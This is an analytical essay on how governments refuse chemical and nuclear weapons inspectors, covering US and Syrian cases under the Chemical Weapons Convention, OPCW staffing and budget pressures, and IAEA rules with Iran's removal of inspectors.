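The main argument for letting governments refuse inspectors without explanation is that an explanation can expose an intelligence source. Suppose a government has tapped an intelligence officer's telephone and learned that the officer meets an inspector from the same country. If the government had to give its evidence to the Technical Secretariat, people of many nationalities might read it, and the officer would soon stop using that telephone. Even a vague statement that evidence exists would warn the officer.

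A refusal can reveal a government's suspicion even if the government gives no reason. If the OPCW employs eight of the engineer's compatriots and the neighbour refuses only her, the intelligence service can guess that the neighbour suspects her. The neighbour could hide its suspicion better by refusing some or all of the others as well. The right to refuse without explanation, which is meant to protect sources, may therefore lead a careful government to refuse people it has nothing against.

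Unexplained refusals also avoid public quarrels. The refusing state doesn't have to accuse a foreign inspector of spying, and her government doesn't have to defend her. If the suspicion is wrong, she may lose some assignments, but there is no accusation of spying against her on file in The Hague.

The right to refuse inspectors probably made the treaty easier to ratify too. Legislators were being asked to open private factories to foreigners, and their governments could promise to keep out anyone they distrusted without having to argue about it. American law offers some indirect support for this. Congress barred judicial review of refusals and put an FBI agent on inspection visits, so it evidently cared about controlling who came in. But it passed these provisions after the United States had joined, so they are not direct evidence of what persuaded the senators who approved the treaty.

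The main argument against unexplained refusals is that a government can use them for political purposes. Suppose the engineer's country expels the neighbour's ambassador, and a week later the neighbour refuses all eight of her compatriots. Her country might assume this was retaliation and refuse the neighbour's inspectors in return. Each government could privately claim security reasons, and neither could show that the other was lying.

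The system is also unfair to the engineer, who can't answer an accusation she has never heard. If the United States refused her because it wrongly believed she had once belonged to a terrorist group, she couldn't appeal in an American court.

Requiring governments to give reasons for refusals would probably not help much. They could write "national security" every time, and the US national security ground is broad enough to cover almost anyone from a hostile country. A requirement to give evidence would be harder to evade, but governments with real evidence would lose sources by complying. Some governments would probably stop sending refusals and leave visa applications unanswered instead.

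The need to protect intelligence is a good reason for governments to keep their explanations for refusing inspectors secret, but it is a weak reason to hide how many they have refused. Publishing each state party's total, without names or reasons, would be much less harmful than publishing the explanations. It would seldom put a source at risk, and it would let other governments see whether a country had refused three inspectors or sixty.

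## Recorded refusals, from named nationals to withheld visas

The press seems to have reported only one use of the right to refuse inspectors. In early 1998 Jane's Defence Weekly, a British military magazine, reported that the United States had struck Cuban and Iranian inspectors off its list. The other recorded cases come from Syria, which kept OPCW staff out by withholding visas.

| When | State | People kept out | Method | Reason given | Result |
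|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 or shortly before | United States | Cuban and Iranian inspectors, number unknown | Struck their names off the inspector list | None officially; "apparently" political and security reasons | Inspections in the United States went on |
| May 2019 | Syria | Investigation and Identification Team | Visa refusal | Syria did not recognise the team | The team worked from outside Syria |
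| April to September 2021 | Syria | Officers due to take their turn in the OPCW's Damascus office | Late replies to visa requests | None in the OPCW's account | Office without OPCW staff for three months in all |
| August 2021 | Syria | One expert on the Declaration Assessment Team | Visa refusal | None in the OPCW's account | The Director-General kept the whole team back |

### Cubans and Iranians

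The American case survives in *Cuban, Iranian inspectors banned by USA* (1998), a magazine report copied to the mailing list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. According to the report, which gave no names, numbers or dates, the U.S. government had removed Cuban and Iranian nationals from the list of inspectors for American chemical weapons sites. The United States had no diplomatic relations with either country and counted both among seven "terrorist states", and the magazine inferred that the objections were about politics and security.

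This is thin evidence. No second source seems to have reported the refusals, and the article contains mistakes. The reporter called the OPCW's staff United Nations inspectors, although the OPCW is a separate organisation, and wrote that the United States was determining the composition of the team, when a state can only strike out names and has no say in who replaces them. The refusals probably did happen, though, because the article describes the 30-day rule more or less correctly and the diplomat it quotes did not question that they had happened.

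The United States probably refused the Iranians in December 1997 or January 1998, unless the OPCW had hired them before their country joined the treaty. Only citizens of states parties may be inspectors, and Iran ratified on 3 November 1997 and became bound 30 days later. The article mentions Iraq's quarrel with United Nations inspectors over an American team leader, Scott Ritter, which suggests it was written in January 1998. Cuba was a member almost from the start, so Cubans could have been on the first list, which the Director-General sent out on 20 May 1997. Congress did not write the American grounds for refusal into law until October 1998, so whoever made the decision relied on the treaty alone.

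The refusals probably affected only a few people. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997), the Harvard Sussex Program's quarterly journal on chemical and biological weapons, reported that the OPCW's Inspectorate had 111 staff from 44 states parties in September 1997, an average of two or three per country. A few months later, the *Bulletin* put the total at about 126 inspectors and assistants.

Inspections in the United States continued. By the following May the OPCW had made 165 inspections in 25 countries, The CBW Conventions Bulletin (1998) reported in June. Inspectors permanently monitored three American plants that were destroying chemical weapons, and a new team came from The Hague every six weeks. Cuba and Iran both took seats on the Executive Council on 12 May 1998, so each could have complained there about the treatment of its citizens. The journal's review of the OPCW's spring mentions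 no such complaint, but the Council did much of its work in private. It isn't known whether either country refused American inspectors in return.

American officials were strict with the inspectors they did admit. *Still Rudderless* (1999), Smithson's critical study of the treaty's first two years, describes an early inspection at which the team had brought the wrong electrical adapter. The American hosts would neither lend the inspectors one nor let them buy one nearby, because the OPCW had not approved a borrowed or new adapter as inspection equipment. On another occasion, American officials rejected equipment because the tape sealing it had a different name from the one on the approved list. Smithson added that they became more cooperative on some later inspections. Officials this strict about equipment would probably not have hesitated to refuse individual inspectors, which the treaty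 plainly allowed.

An Asian diplomat told the magazine that the United States was "exercising the same right it refuses to concede to the Iraqis". Iraq was objecting to a team in which 15 of the 28 weapons inspectors were American or British. Its ambassador to the United Nations argued that both governments were openly hostile to Iraq, and that this affected the team's impartiality. The legal positions were quite different, as the diplomat partly admitted. The Security Council had imposed inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the United States had joined a treaty that lets every member refuse inspectors. But neither Iraq nor the United States wanted citizens of a hostile state looking around its military sites, or to have to prove anything against them individually.

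### Why there is no public count

The Technical Secretariat must know how many refusals it has received, because it has to check whom the host has accepted before putting together a team. It was keeping track from the first summer. The Harvard Sussex Program reported that the Director-General told the Executive Council at the end of July 1997 that 56 states parties had completed the designation process for the first list.

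About 95 countries belonged to the treaty by then, so some 40 had not finished ten weeks after he sent the list. Most likely, many governments had never acknowledged the list, so their 30 days had not begun. The Director-General may instead have counted only the governments that had replied in writing. The figure counts governments that had dealt with the list, so it doesn't show how many names they struck off.

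No published total of refusals has come to light since. The OPCW's public *Summary of Verification Activities in 2014* (2015) lists 352 inspections, 16,663 days of inspectors' work, 16 new inspectors in training and 24 inspections that raised an issue needing further attention, but its pages on inspections and training give no figure for inspectors whom governments refused. According to the report, the Technical Secretariat met its aims at every inspection that year, so refusals can't have caused any of them to fail, though they may have made teams harder to assemble.

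One reason for the gap is how the OPCW reports to its members. The treaty entitles states parties to "general reports" on inspections, and in the early years the OPCW took this to mean reports that did not normally name countries. In April 1998 some members of the Executive Council pressed for names, and others replied that this went beyond the treaty. According to delegations in The Hague, the OPCW would in future name countries that consented. By September, The CBW Conventions Bulletin was reporting that only a few had consented.

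Between 1 June and 28 July 1997, inspectors visited twelve countries, three of which asked the OPCW not to disclose the visits publicly. The summary for 2014 still uses "A State Party" for one country that had owned and destroyed chemical weapons, because its government treats the country's name as highly protected information. The country is widely believed to be South Korea.

Governments also classify most of the paperwork. By 15 July 1998 they had put secrecy markings on 82 percent of the 23,607 pages of declaration material they had sent to The Hague, and 78 percent of the 232 final inspection reports carried one of the two highest markings. The Director-General complained that this overclassification cost his staff time and money. These figures don't cover letters refusing inspectors, but they suggest that a government would probably decline to publish its refusals if asked.

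Reports on treaty violations don't fill the gap, because refusing an inspector is lawful. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) certifies Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria as violators. Its findings against Iran concern an undeclared transfer of weapons to Libya, undeclared riot-control chemicals and an incomplete declaration of a production facility. If Iran had refused every American inspector since 1997, the refusals would have had no obvious place among those findings. The State Department also sends Congress a classified version that contains more information.

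Finally, the people who know about refusals have little reason to discuss them. The state that refused an inspector may be protecting an intelligence source, the inspector's own government may not want to publicize that others distrust its citizens, and the Technical Secretariat needs both governments to cooperate. For her study, Smithson confirmed whatever was not already public by interviewing people outside the Technical Secretariat who asked to stay anonymous. She warned that some governments might consider the details sensitive, though much of what she revealed was about electrical adapters and munition tags.

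The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often states use their right to refuse inspectors. A lawful refusal becomes public only if somebody leaks it, while a visa refusal can become public because the Director-General has grounds to complain about it. Two countries appear in the record, but the number that have refused inspectors could be anywhere from a few to dozens.

### Syria and the team it did not recognise

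Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under international pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus. In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's Conference told the Technical Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, OPCW investigators had established only whether an attack had happened. The Technical Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team for this, and in May 2019 Syria refused visas to the team's members.

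Syria argued that the treaty gave the Conference no power to assign blame for attacks, so the decision was unlawful and Syria did not have to deal with the team. Russia, Syria's main ally, also rejected the decision. The OPCW maintained that the Conference had adopted the decision properly and that every state party must cooperate with the Technical Secretariat. Syria had voted against the decision, but the treaty does not exempt states that are outvoted.

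Syria objected to the team's job and would have refused visas to anyone assigned to it, so the OPCW could not have solved the problem by choosing members of other nationalities. The members worked from outside the country, with interviews, samples, satellite images and documents gathered earlier or elsewhere. In April 2020 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The visa refusals did not prevent this finding, but they let Syria object that the investigators had never visited the places they wrote about.

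### The expert with more than 20 visits

The 2021 dispute was about one person. The Declaration Assessment Team is a group of OPCW specialists who question Syria about gaps in its original account of its chemical weapons. The team had held 24 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials and wanted to hold the next from 18 May to 1 June 2021. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council what happened next.

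Syria first replied on 16 August, eleven weeks after the visit should have ended. It offered 12 to 27 October instead, but said it had not approved every team member's visa, and it confirmed this in later letters. The expert it refused had been to Syria more than 20 times in the previous seven years. Arias answered that he would not send anyone until the whole team had visas.

Arias did not report a reason for the refusal. In later Security Council debates, Syrian diplomats argued that they had approved the rest of the team and asked the OPCW to replace one expert, and that the OPCW was holding up the work over one person. Syria's supporters questioned the expert's objectivity. Arias held that Syria had no right to choose among the people he sent.

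After more than 20 visits by the expert, it is hard to believe that Syria had only just discovered something about their background. A government that suspected spying would hardly have issued visas for seven years, though it could have received new information. Someone who had followed the file for that long would also have remembered what Syrian officials said in 2015 and noticed when their story changed. That would give a government with something to hide a good reason to want a newcomer, but even a government with nothing to hide might see seven years of questions from the same person as a grudge. The two sides have not published enough to prove either explanation.

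Meanwhile, the OPCW had trouble staffing its small permanent office in Damascus, known as the Command Post. Its officers serve in rotation, and Syria was slow to answer their visa requests. Twice between April and September 2021, the office had no OPCW staff, for a total of three months. Staff there work with the Syrian authorities and the United Nations security service to plan visits safely, so the gaps also disrupted planning for other missions.

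Arias offered Syrian officials a three- or four-day meeting in The Hague, but he did not think it could replace a visit. From the Netherlands, the team could not interview Syrians connected with the outstanding questions, go to sites, take samples or look through documents.

During the gap, Syria reported on 9 July that an attack on 8 June had hit a military installation housing a former chemical weapons plant connected with a question the team had recently raised. Syria said the attack had also destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. The OPCW had inspected those cylinders the previous November at a different site about 60 kilometres away, and had told Syria not to move them without its written consent. On 15 July it asked for information about the move and for any remains of the cylinders, but by October it had received no answer. If the May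 visit had gone ahead, the team might have seen the installation a week or more before the attack, though it might not have asked to go there.

The visa delays may have been retaliation, though Arias did not say so. He dated the delays and the last OPCW deployment to April 2021, the same month the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW because of its use of chemical weapons. The vote, on 21 April, was 87 to 15, according to the U.S. Department of State, and it was the first time the Conference had suspended any state party's rights.

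The suspension also left the OPCW with less leverage over Syria. Suspending a member's rights is the strongest penalty the Conference can impose directly, and it had just done that to Syria for something much more serious than withholding a visa. Other states could still take the matter to the Security Council, but Russia had a veto there.

### Could Syria have objected instead?

Syria might have been able to keep the expert out without breaking any rule. Objections under paragraph 4 take effect after 30 days, so one that reached The Hague on 16 August, the day Syria first replied about the October visit, would have taken effect on 15 September, nearly four weeks before the team was due. If Syria had been an ordinary host and the expert an ordinary inspector, Arias would have had to leave the expert behind.

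Unlike an ordinary host, Syria was also bound by Security Council Resolution 2118, adopted when it joined the treaty, which ordered it to accept personnel designated by the OPCW and give them immediate and unfettered access. In 2021 Arias told the Council that the treaty, the OPCW's decisions and the Security Council's resolutions together required Syria to accept the people the Technical Secretariat sent. Obligations under the United Nations Charter take priority over those under other treaties, so on his reading, objecting to an inspector would have been as unlawful as refusing the visa.

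The Security Council probably did not mean to let Syria choose its inspectors, since the Syrian government had just been accused of gassing its own citizens. A lawyer for Syria could argue that "designated" has a technical meaning in the Chemical Weapons Convention and covers only inspectors whom the host has accepted, so Syria kept its right to object to inspectors. This argument is not very convincing, because states parties already had to admit the inspectors they had accepted, and the Council's order to accept personnel would have added little.

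It is also unclear whether the paragraph 4 procedure covered the expert at all. According to *Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Huang 1998), a paper by an OPCW director, governments receive separate lists of inspectors for routine inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use of chemical weapons. Consultations about a faulty declaration don't fit neatly under any of them. The refused expert may not have been on a list, in which case Syria had no designation to object to, and the rule that governments must issue two-year visas would not have applied either, because it covers only people on the lists. In his statement, Arias cited the general duty to cooperate in Article VII and Syria's special obligations, but not the visa rule, which suggests that his lawyers did not regard this as a simple case of a designated inspector without a visa.

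Objections under paragraph 4 would not have blocked the Investigation and Identification Team. They apply to one person at a time, and the OPCW could have replaced each member Syria struck out. Objecting to members by name might also have implied that the team was legitimate, which Syria denied.

Whether Syria could lawfully have had the expert removed depends mostly on Resolution 2118. Without the resolution, a one-line letter would probably have been enough if the expert was on an inspector list, but under it Syria probably had no lawful way to remove the expert. That may be why it turned to withholding visas, but a simpler explanation is that this was easier. Its officials were already slow to issue visas to the staff of the Damascus office, and they needed no legal argument to continue.

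Syria's choice of method affected who took the blame. If Syria had lawfully objected and the OPCW had then refused to send anyone else, the OPCW would have been holding up the work. Because Syria withheld a visa, Arias could tell the Executive Council that refusals to issue visas, along with unanswered letters, were "hampering" the Technical Secretariat's work. The treaty uses almost the same word in its rule on when a Director-General must report a state for refusing too many inspectors, although Arias did not invoke that rule.

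Arias was probably right, at first, to refuse to send the team without one of its experts. Sending it without the expert would have shown Syria and other governments that a state could remove a specialist by ignoring a visa application, and Syria could have done the same to the next one who asked awkward questions. But nobody from the team visited the sites while the two sides argued, and a smaller team could at least have collected samples. The argument for holding out became weaker the longer Syria showed that it didn't mind the delay.

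### From stalemate to a new government

The stalemate lasted through 2022, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, repeatedly told the Security Council that Syria had not given the expert a visa. The Technical Secretariat tried to continue its consultations with Syria by letter. In 2023 it sent a smaller group to Syria for limited work, giving up at least part of Arias's condition. Consultations in Damascus had resumed by 2024, but most of the questions about Syria's declaration remained open.

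Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Two months later Arias travelled to Damascus to meet the new authorities, who promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting sites that the old government had never declared. Syria regained its voting rights in July 2026. The Conference had suspended those rights over chemical attacks, not visa refusals, so Syria did not regain them as a reward for admitting inspectors. It would have been difficult to regain them without admitting inspectors, though.

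No OPCW decision had forced the old government to let the expert in. Syria's behaviour changed because that government lost a civil war. The inspectors' work there is not over. The list of *OPCW institutional documents* on the CBW Events database shows that the OPCW was still publishing regular progress reports on the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme in autumn 2026.

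## What refusals do to the inspectorate's staffing

Syria's refusal of one expert held up a whole team because Arias would not send the others without that person. When a state lawfully refuses an ordinary inspector, the Technical Secretariat can send somebody else. How much the refusal strains staffing depends on how many inspectors the Secretariat employs, how rare their skills are and whether several states refuse the same people.

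### Hired for seven years

Under Article VIII of the treaty, efficiency, competence and integrity are the paramount consideration in hiring staff, with "due regard" for recruiting them from as wide a geographical area as possible. The OPCW may therefore use nationality to choose between two good chemists, but it should not hire a weak one because of nationality. In 2023, the OPCW held recruitment webinars with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that monitors nuclear tests to reach new candidates, according to its annual report for that year (OPCW, 2024).

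Inspectors cannot spend their whole careers at the OPCW. Its job advertisement *Head of Inspection Team Personnel, Contingency and Chemical Demilitarisation Unit* offers a two-year contract with six months' probation and describes a seven-year limit on professional staff's total service. The limit regularly frees posts for citizens of other countries, but it also means the OPCW is always training replacements.

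New inspectors usually arrive in groups. Seven joined in October 2017 and finished their mandatory training by the end of December, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2018), an annual note to the Executive Council. The 2020 edition of the *Update* records a group of 14 in 2019, and the 2025 edition records 11 new inspectors who had completed their training. If everyone stayed seven years, hiring seven to 14 inspectors a year would sustain an inspectorate of about 50 to 100.

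If the OPCW sends governments the names of new inspectors when they arrive for training, the 30 days for refusing them will normally run out before they are ready to travel. Planners then know where each inspector can go, except in countries that have not acknowledged the list.

We found no recent public total of inspectors. The OPCW had about 126 inspectors and assistants in early 1998. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias reported that 53 inspectors had taken at least one training course in the previous five months, so there were at least that many. By the OPCW's count, their workload fell from 16,663 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) in 2014 to 5,908 in 2023, and 2,572 of the 2023 days were spent at American plants that were destroying the last declared chemical weapons. Those plants finished in July 2023, so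 the inspectorate may well be smaller than it was in 1998.

The current mix of nationalities is also unclear. The OPCW (2025) listed "Composition of the Technical Secretariat" on the Executive Council's agenda for July 2025, so member governments probably receive the figures.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states parties in 2025, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The other 154 states parties hosted none, so any refusals by them could not have affected that year's industry inspections. Refusals matter most when they come from a country with a large chemical industry.

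### What ten refusals cost

As an invented example, suppose the OPCW has 100 inspectors and a state refuses ten of them. If a planner drew a team of four at random, the probability that all four were acceptable would be 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97, or about 65 percent. About one team in three would therefore include somebody the state had refused.

Now suppose the team will visit two countries on one trip to save on flights, and the second state has refused 15 other inspectors. Only 75 people can go to both, and the chance that a random team of four is acceptable drops to 31 percent. The chances for other team sizes are as follows.

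| Team size | 10 of 100 refused | 25 of 100 refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 56% |
| 4 | 65% | 31% |
| 6 | 52% | 17% |
| 30 (a large challenge inspection) | 2% | Under 0.01% |

Planners choose teams from the list of people the host has accepted rather than at random, so the chance of sending an unacceptable team should be close to zero. The percentages show why they have to check the list every time instead of sending whoever is next on the rota.

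Once the inspectorate checks for refusals before assigning teams, ten refusals have little effect on staffing. Suppose 100 inspectors carry out 200 inspections a year in teams of three. That makes 600 places to fill, or six trips per inspector. If the state that refused ten of them hosts 20 inspections, the other 90 inspectors can fill those 60 places, while the refused ten make their usual six trips each to other countries. Some inspectors go to different countries than they otherwise would, but nobody makes more trips.

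The work becomes uneven only if the same ten inspectors are unwelcome nearly everywhere. If the states that host 190 of the 200 inspections refused them, the ten could fill at most 30 places between them, or three trips each, half the usual six. Even in this extreme case, their colleagues would each make about 6.3 trips instead of six, an increase they would hardly notice.

The two examples assume that any inspector can replace any other. This is roughly true of a visit to a fertiliser plant, but less so of work with old munitions. Suppose the OPCW has eight munitions specialists, and a state that needs 40 specialist trips a year refuses three of them. The remaining five must each make eight trips there a year instead of five. If two of the five are on leave, one is training and one is in Syria, only one is available. An inspectorate for AI labs would face the same problem if it depended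 on a few specialists.

The three could make up for this by doing more munitions work elsewhere, but there might not be much. In 2023 the OPCW made 17 inspections of old or abandoned chemical weapons, and at least 12 concerned weapons that Japan left in China. If China refused a munitions specialist, she would lose most of her field work and her colleagues would have to take it on. There is no public evidence that China has refused one.

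If the OPCW had 60 inspectors instead of 100 and a state refused ten of them, a random team of four would be acceptable to that state only 47 percent of the time. The treaty requires a state to accept enough inspectors for the work, but a number of refusals that was harmless when the OPCW was larger could become a nuisance as it shrinks.

### Looking for the effects

There is no documented case in which a lawful refusal changed whom the OPCW hired or how it rotated its staff. Refusals must affect who is chosen for a team, since only accepted inspectors can go, but no public source records how often planners have had to remove an inspector for that reason.

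Syria's visa refusals and delays caused the best documented disruption, but they affected unusual missions, for which the OPCW had few people to choose from.

The annual *Update* is the most likely place for a complaint about refusals, because the states parties asked the Director-General to use it to report problems with his readiness for a challenge inspection. The 2025 edition lists what governments have failed to do:

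- 29 states parties issued visas valid for a year or less instead of the required two.
- 20 had not answered the OPCW's questions about visas, or had sent information that did not apply to inspectors.
- 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspection teams.
- 107 had not supplied any information about the radio frequencies that teams could use.

The list does not mention refused inspectors. The OPCW may have left them out because refusing an inspector is lawful. But if refusals had made it hard to assemble a large team, the Director-General would have had good reason to say so, and he could have done it without naming any country. The omission suggests that refusals were at most a modest problem in 2025, though they may still matter to individual inspectors.

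The record of completed inspections supports this. The OPCW completed all 200 industry inspections planned for 2025. In 2023 it completed 196 of 200 and blamed "operational constraints" outside its control, without explaining what they were. It also canceled four visits to former weapons plants in Libya and Iraq that year because of poor security.

In March 2026 Arias warned that some of the year's industry inspections might not go ahead. He cited worsening security, the rising cost of travel and "operational restrictions in several States Parties". These restrictions could include refusals or visa trouble, but they could equally be closed airspace, and he did not elaborate.

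Refusals could also influence hiring without any record showing it. The OPCW can rehire former inspectors, and when the Director-General considers one, he already knows which governments refused her the first time. Between two equally good candidates, he might well prefer the one who can travel anywhere. The 2025 *Update* reports that he has rehired people with strong performance records but does not mention how many governments had accepted them.

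### Losing people to the calendar

The OPCW probably loses far more expertise to its seven-year limit on service than to refusals, because the limit removes an inspector from all inspections rather than just those in one country. In an inspectorate of 100 with a steady intake, about 14 people would reach the limit every year.

In June 2018, 52 percent of inspectors had less than two years' experience at the OPCW. If the same number had joined each year and everyone had stayed for seven years, the figure would have been about 29 percent, so hiring must have been uneven or many people must have left early. The OPCW responded with more training and smaller teams for special missions, which it drew partly from staff outside the Inspectorate. A smaller team is less likely to include somebody the host has refused, as the table above shows, but each member is harder to replace. Staff from outside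 the Inspectorate also can't inspect unless the host has accepted them.

The 2025 *Update* attributes difficulties in "planning and balancing technical specialities" to the limit. The 2020 edition reports that "fewer and fewer" candidates have experience with chemical weapons, because the treaty has succeeded and almost nobody now makes or stores them legally.

Member governments have loosened the limit several times without abolishing it. In 2017 they renewed an existing permission for the Director-General to rehire former inspectors and agreed to review it two years later (OPCW, 2019). In December 2023 they allowed him to extend contracts one year at a time, up to three years past the limit, in a very few exceptional cases (OPCW, 2023). They renewed the permission to rehire inspectors in *Rehiring of Inspectors* (OPCW, 2024), stressing the need to keep expertise specific to chemical weapons.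 In March 2025 the Executive Council extended rehiring to other posts, with at most 20 such posts at a time and only one return per person (OPCW, 2025).

A government's refusal of an inspector never expires, but because of the seven-year limit on service, in most cases it stops mattering when she leaves. It is less clear what happens if she returns for a second term. If the OPCW proposes her again as a new name, the state that refused her has to remember to refuse her again.

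Training and travel also keep people off inspections. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors spent 984 days on training courses, which seems to be almost as long as they spent on industry inspections. The OPCW completed 91 of those inspections in the same months, which would have taken about 1,040 inspector-days at the 2023 average of 11.4 per inspection. The OPCW has also needed specialists in Syria, where it has rotated teams through Damascus since October 2025. When Arias spoke in March, seven staff members were stuck there until it was safe enough to travel home.

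### The money runs out

By November 2026 the OPCW had a much bigger staffing problem than refusals. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and had exhausted its €8 million reserve, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Straits Times, 2026). She had written to staff the previous Friday that operations would pause in December while managers revised their plans for 2027.

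The United States accounts for most of the gap. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on biological and chemical weapons, told Reuters that by October it had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution for the year. That left about €13.6 million unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the gap. In the email, Dallafior blamed the OPCW's "largest payer" without naming the country. The American embassy in The Hague did not immediately comment.

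The cash shortage had been building up. Arias told the Conference in November 2025 that late payments had forced him to use up the reserve that October (OPCW 2025), although he later put the sum at €3 million. Even when full, the reserve covers only about five weeks of work.

It isn't clear whether the December pause included industry inspections. Dallafior's email mentioned training for member states and missions to Syria as examples. The OPCW made 46 industry inspections in the last 12 weeks of 2025, nearly four a week, so if the pause did include them, a month without any would mean roughly 15 fewer. Nothing in the public record suggests that refusals have ever led to the cancellation of 15 inspections.

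The crisis could also make future refusals more harmful. If the OPCW saves money by leaving posts empty, each refusal will exclude a larger share of the remaining inspectors. If it saves on flights by sending one team to several countries, every member must be acceptable to every host.

The United States is the only country reported in the press to have struck inspectors off its list, and its unpaid bill has probably restricted inspections much more than those refusals did. There is no sign that it withheld the money to restrict inspections. The Trump administration has also left bills from United Nations bodies unpaid while demanding that they reform.

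### An inspector many states refuse

For the OPCW, refusals are mostly a scheduling problem, but they can seriously harm an inspector's career. Suppose her country has bad relations with five states that host 80 of the year's 200 inspections, and all five refuse her. A planner can easily give her as many trips as anyone else from the other 120. But if those five states have the largest chemical industries, she will never see the most complicated plants, and she may fall behind colleagues competing with her to lead teams.

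An inspector whom some states refuse would also be awkward to schedule. A planner who needs four people for a trip through two countries will tend to pick those who can enter both. If her manager is choosing whose two-year contract to renew, he may favour a colleague who can go anywhere. He could describe this as a practical decision unrelated to her nationality, although the governments might have refused her only because of it.

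If the OPCW decided not to renew her contract, she could contest the decision before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears cases against the OPCW. But the tribunal has no authority over the governments that refused her, so winning wouldn't get her into their plants. The OPCW could give her more work in The Hague, such as checking declarations or training newcomers. No public account shows that any inspector has lost a job or a promotion because of refusals, but one who had might not want to publicise it.

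### Does hiring from everywhere help?

Recruiting from many countries limits how many inspectors any one government can exclude by refusing nationalities. If 100 inspectors come from ten countries, ten from each, a host that refuses all citizens of three rivals excludes 30 of them. If they come from 50 countries, two from each, the same policy excludes only six. The OPCW of 1997 was close to the second case, with 111 staff from 44 countries.

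Recruiting widely brings in people from more countries that have enemies, so it may increase the total number of refusals, but those refusals are less likely to stop inspections anywhere. An inspectorate made up entirely of citizens of one alliance would have no trouble in that alliance's own factories, but its rivals might refuse almost everyone. With staff from everywhere, many hosts have somebody they would like to refuse, but few have reason to refuse a large share. The trade-off is a good one for routine inspections, where one competent chemist can replace another.

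Weapons specialists are harder to replace, because the OPCW can't find them everywhere. Only eight states parties have declared chemical weapons stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one country that keeps its name secret. Many of the people who know these weapons best come from those countries' armies and laboratories, and several of the eight have powerful rivals. If a host refused all Americans or all Russians, the OPCW might lose only a few of the inspectors it could send there, but a large share of the munitions experts.

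The OPCW could look for specialists in countries that are still digging up shells from the world wars, such as Belgium, France, Germany and Italy, where it inspected old weapons in 2023. But all four are American allies, so a host that distrusted American inspectors might distrust theirs too.

A recruiter may have to choose between the best munitions expert, whom several important host countries will refuse because of her nationality, and a slightly weaker one whom they will all admit. Article VIII favours the first because it puts competence above everything else. But if the OPCW expects most of its munitions work to be in countries that will refuse her, the second may be more useful.

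## Refusal rules in nuclear and other arms inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In September 2023 Iran removed several of the agency's best uranium enrichment experts from the list of people allowed to inspect there, without breaking any rule. Other arms inspectorates give the host country much less freedom to refuse inspectors.

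### The IAEA has to ask first

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised to accept IAEA inspections under agreements modelled on a standard text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 requires the IAEA to "secure the consent of the State" to each inspector (online copy, Federation of American Scientists). Under paragraph 85, the Director General proposes each official in writing, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts (quoted in teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101, 2025).

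Under the CWC, a state is treated as having accepted a proposed inspector unless it rejects her within 30 days of acknowledging the proposal. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the state to answer, and the IAEA cannot send the inspector until it does. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many countries have also signed, treats an inspector as accepted unless the state rejects her within three months, but Iran does not apply it.

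A state needs no particular grounds for refusing an inspector, and it can withdraw its acceptance at any time. The IAEA must then propose somebody else. Paragraph 9 has no equivalent of the CWC's 30-day delay before an objection takes effect, so an experienced inspector can lose access much faster.

The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors is the check on abuse. If a state's repeated refusal of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". An earlier IAEA document on inspectors has a similar rule, under which he "may" refer such refusals. Neither text defines repeated refusal or appropriate action. Paragraph 9 also refers to refusing to accept a designation, so a state that accepts every inspector and later removes the best ones could argue that the referral rule doesn't cover it. The CWC's rule on reporting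 refusals to the Executive Council has the same gap.

### Iran's removal of the enrichment experts

Iran had used its right before. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, it asked the IAEA to withdraw 38 inspectors. In 2010 it objected to two more, complaining that their reports on its nuclear programme were wrong. Other governments most fear refusals of this kind, made over what inspectors have written. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's head, regretted the decision and expressed full confidence in both inspectors, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

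In its 2015 nuclear deal with six other countries, Iran promised to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150, and to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States had not had diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980, so the deal in effect let Iran keep excluding Americans.

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. He did not give their number or nationality, but press reports at the time, citing unnamed diplomats, put the number at eight and described them as French and German.

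If the reports were right, the core group had about 24 members. Eight inspectors would be only about 6 percent of a list of 140, which is the middle of the range Iran had promised in 2015, though the list may have been shorter by 2023. If the work stayed the same, each remaining core expert would have had to do 50 percent more.

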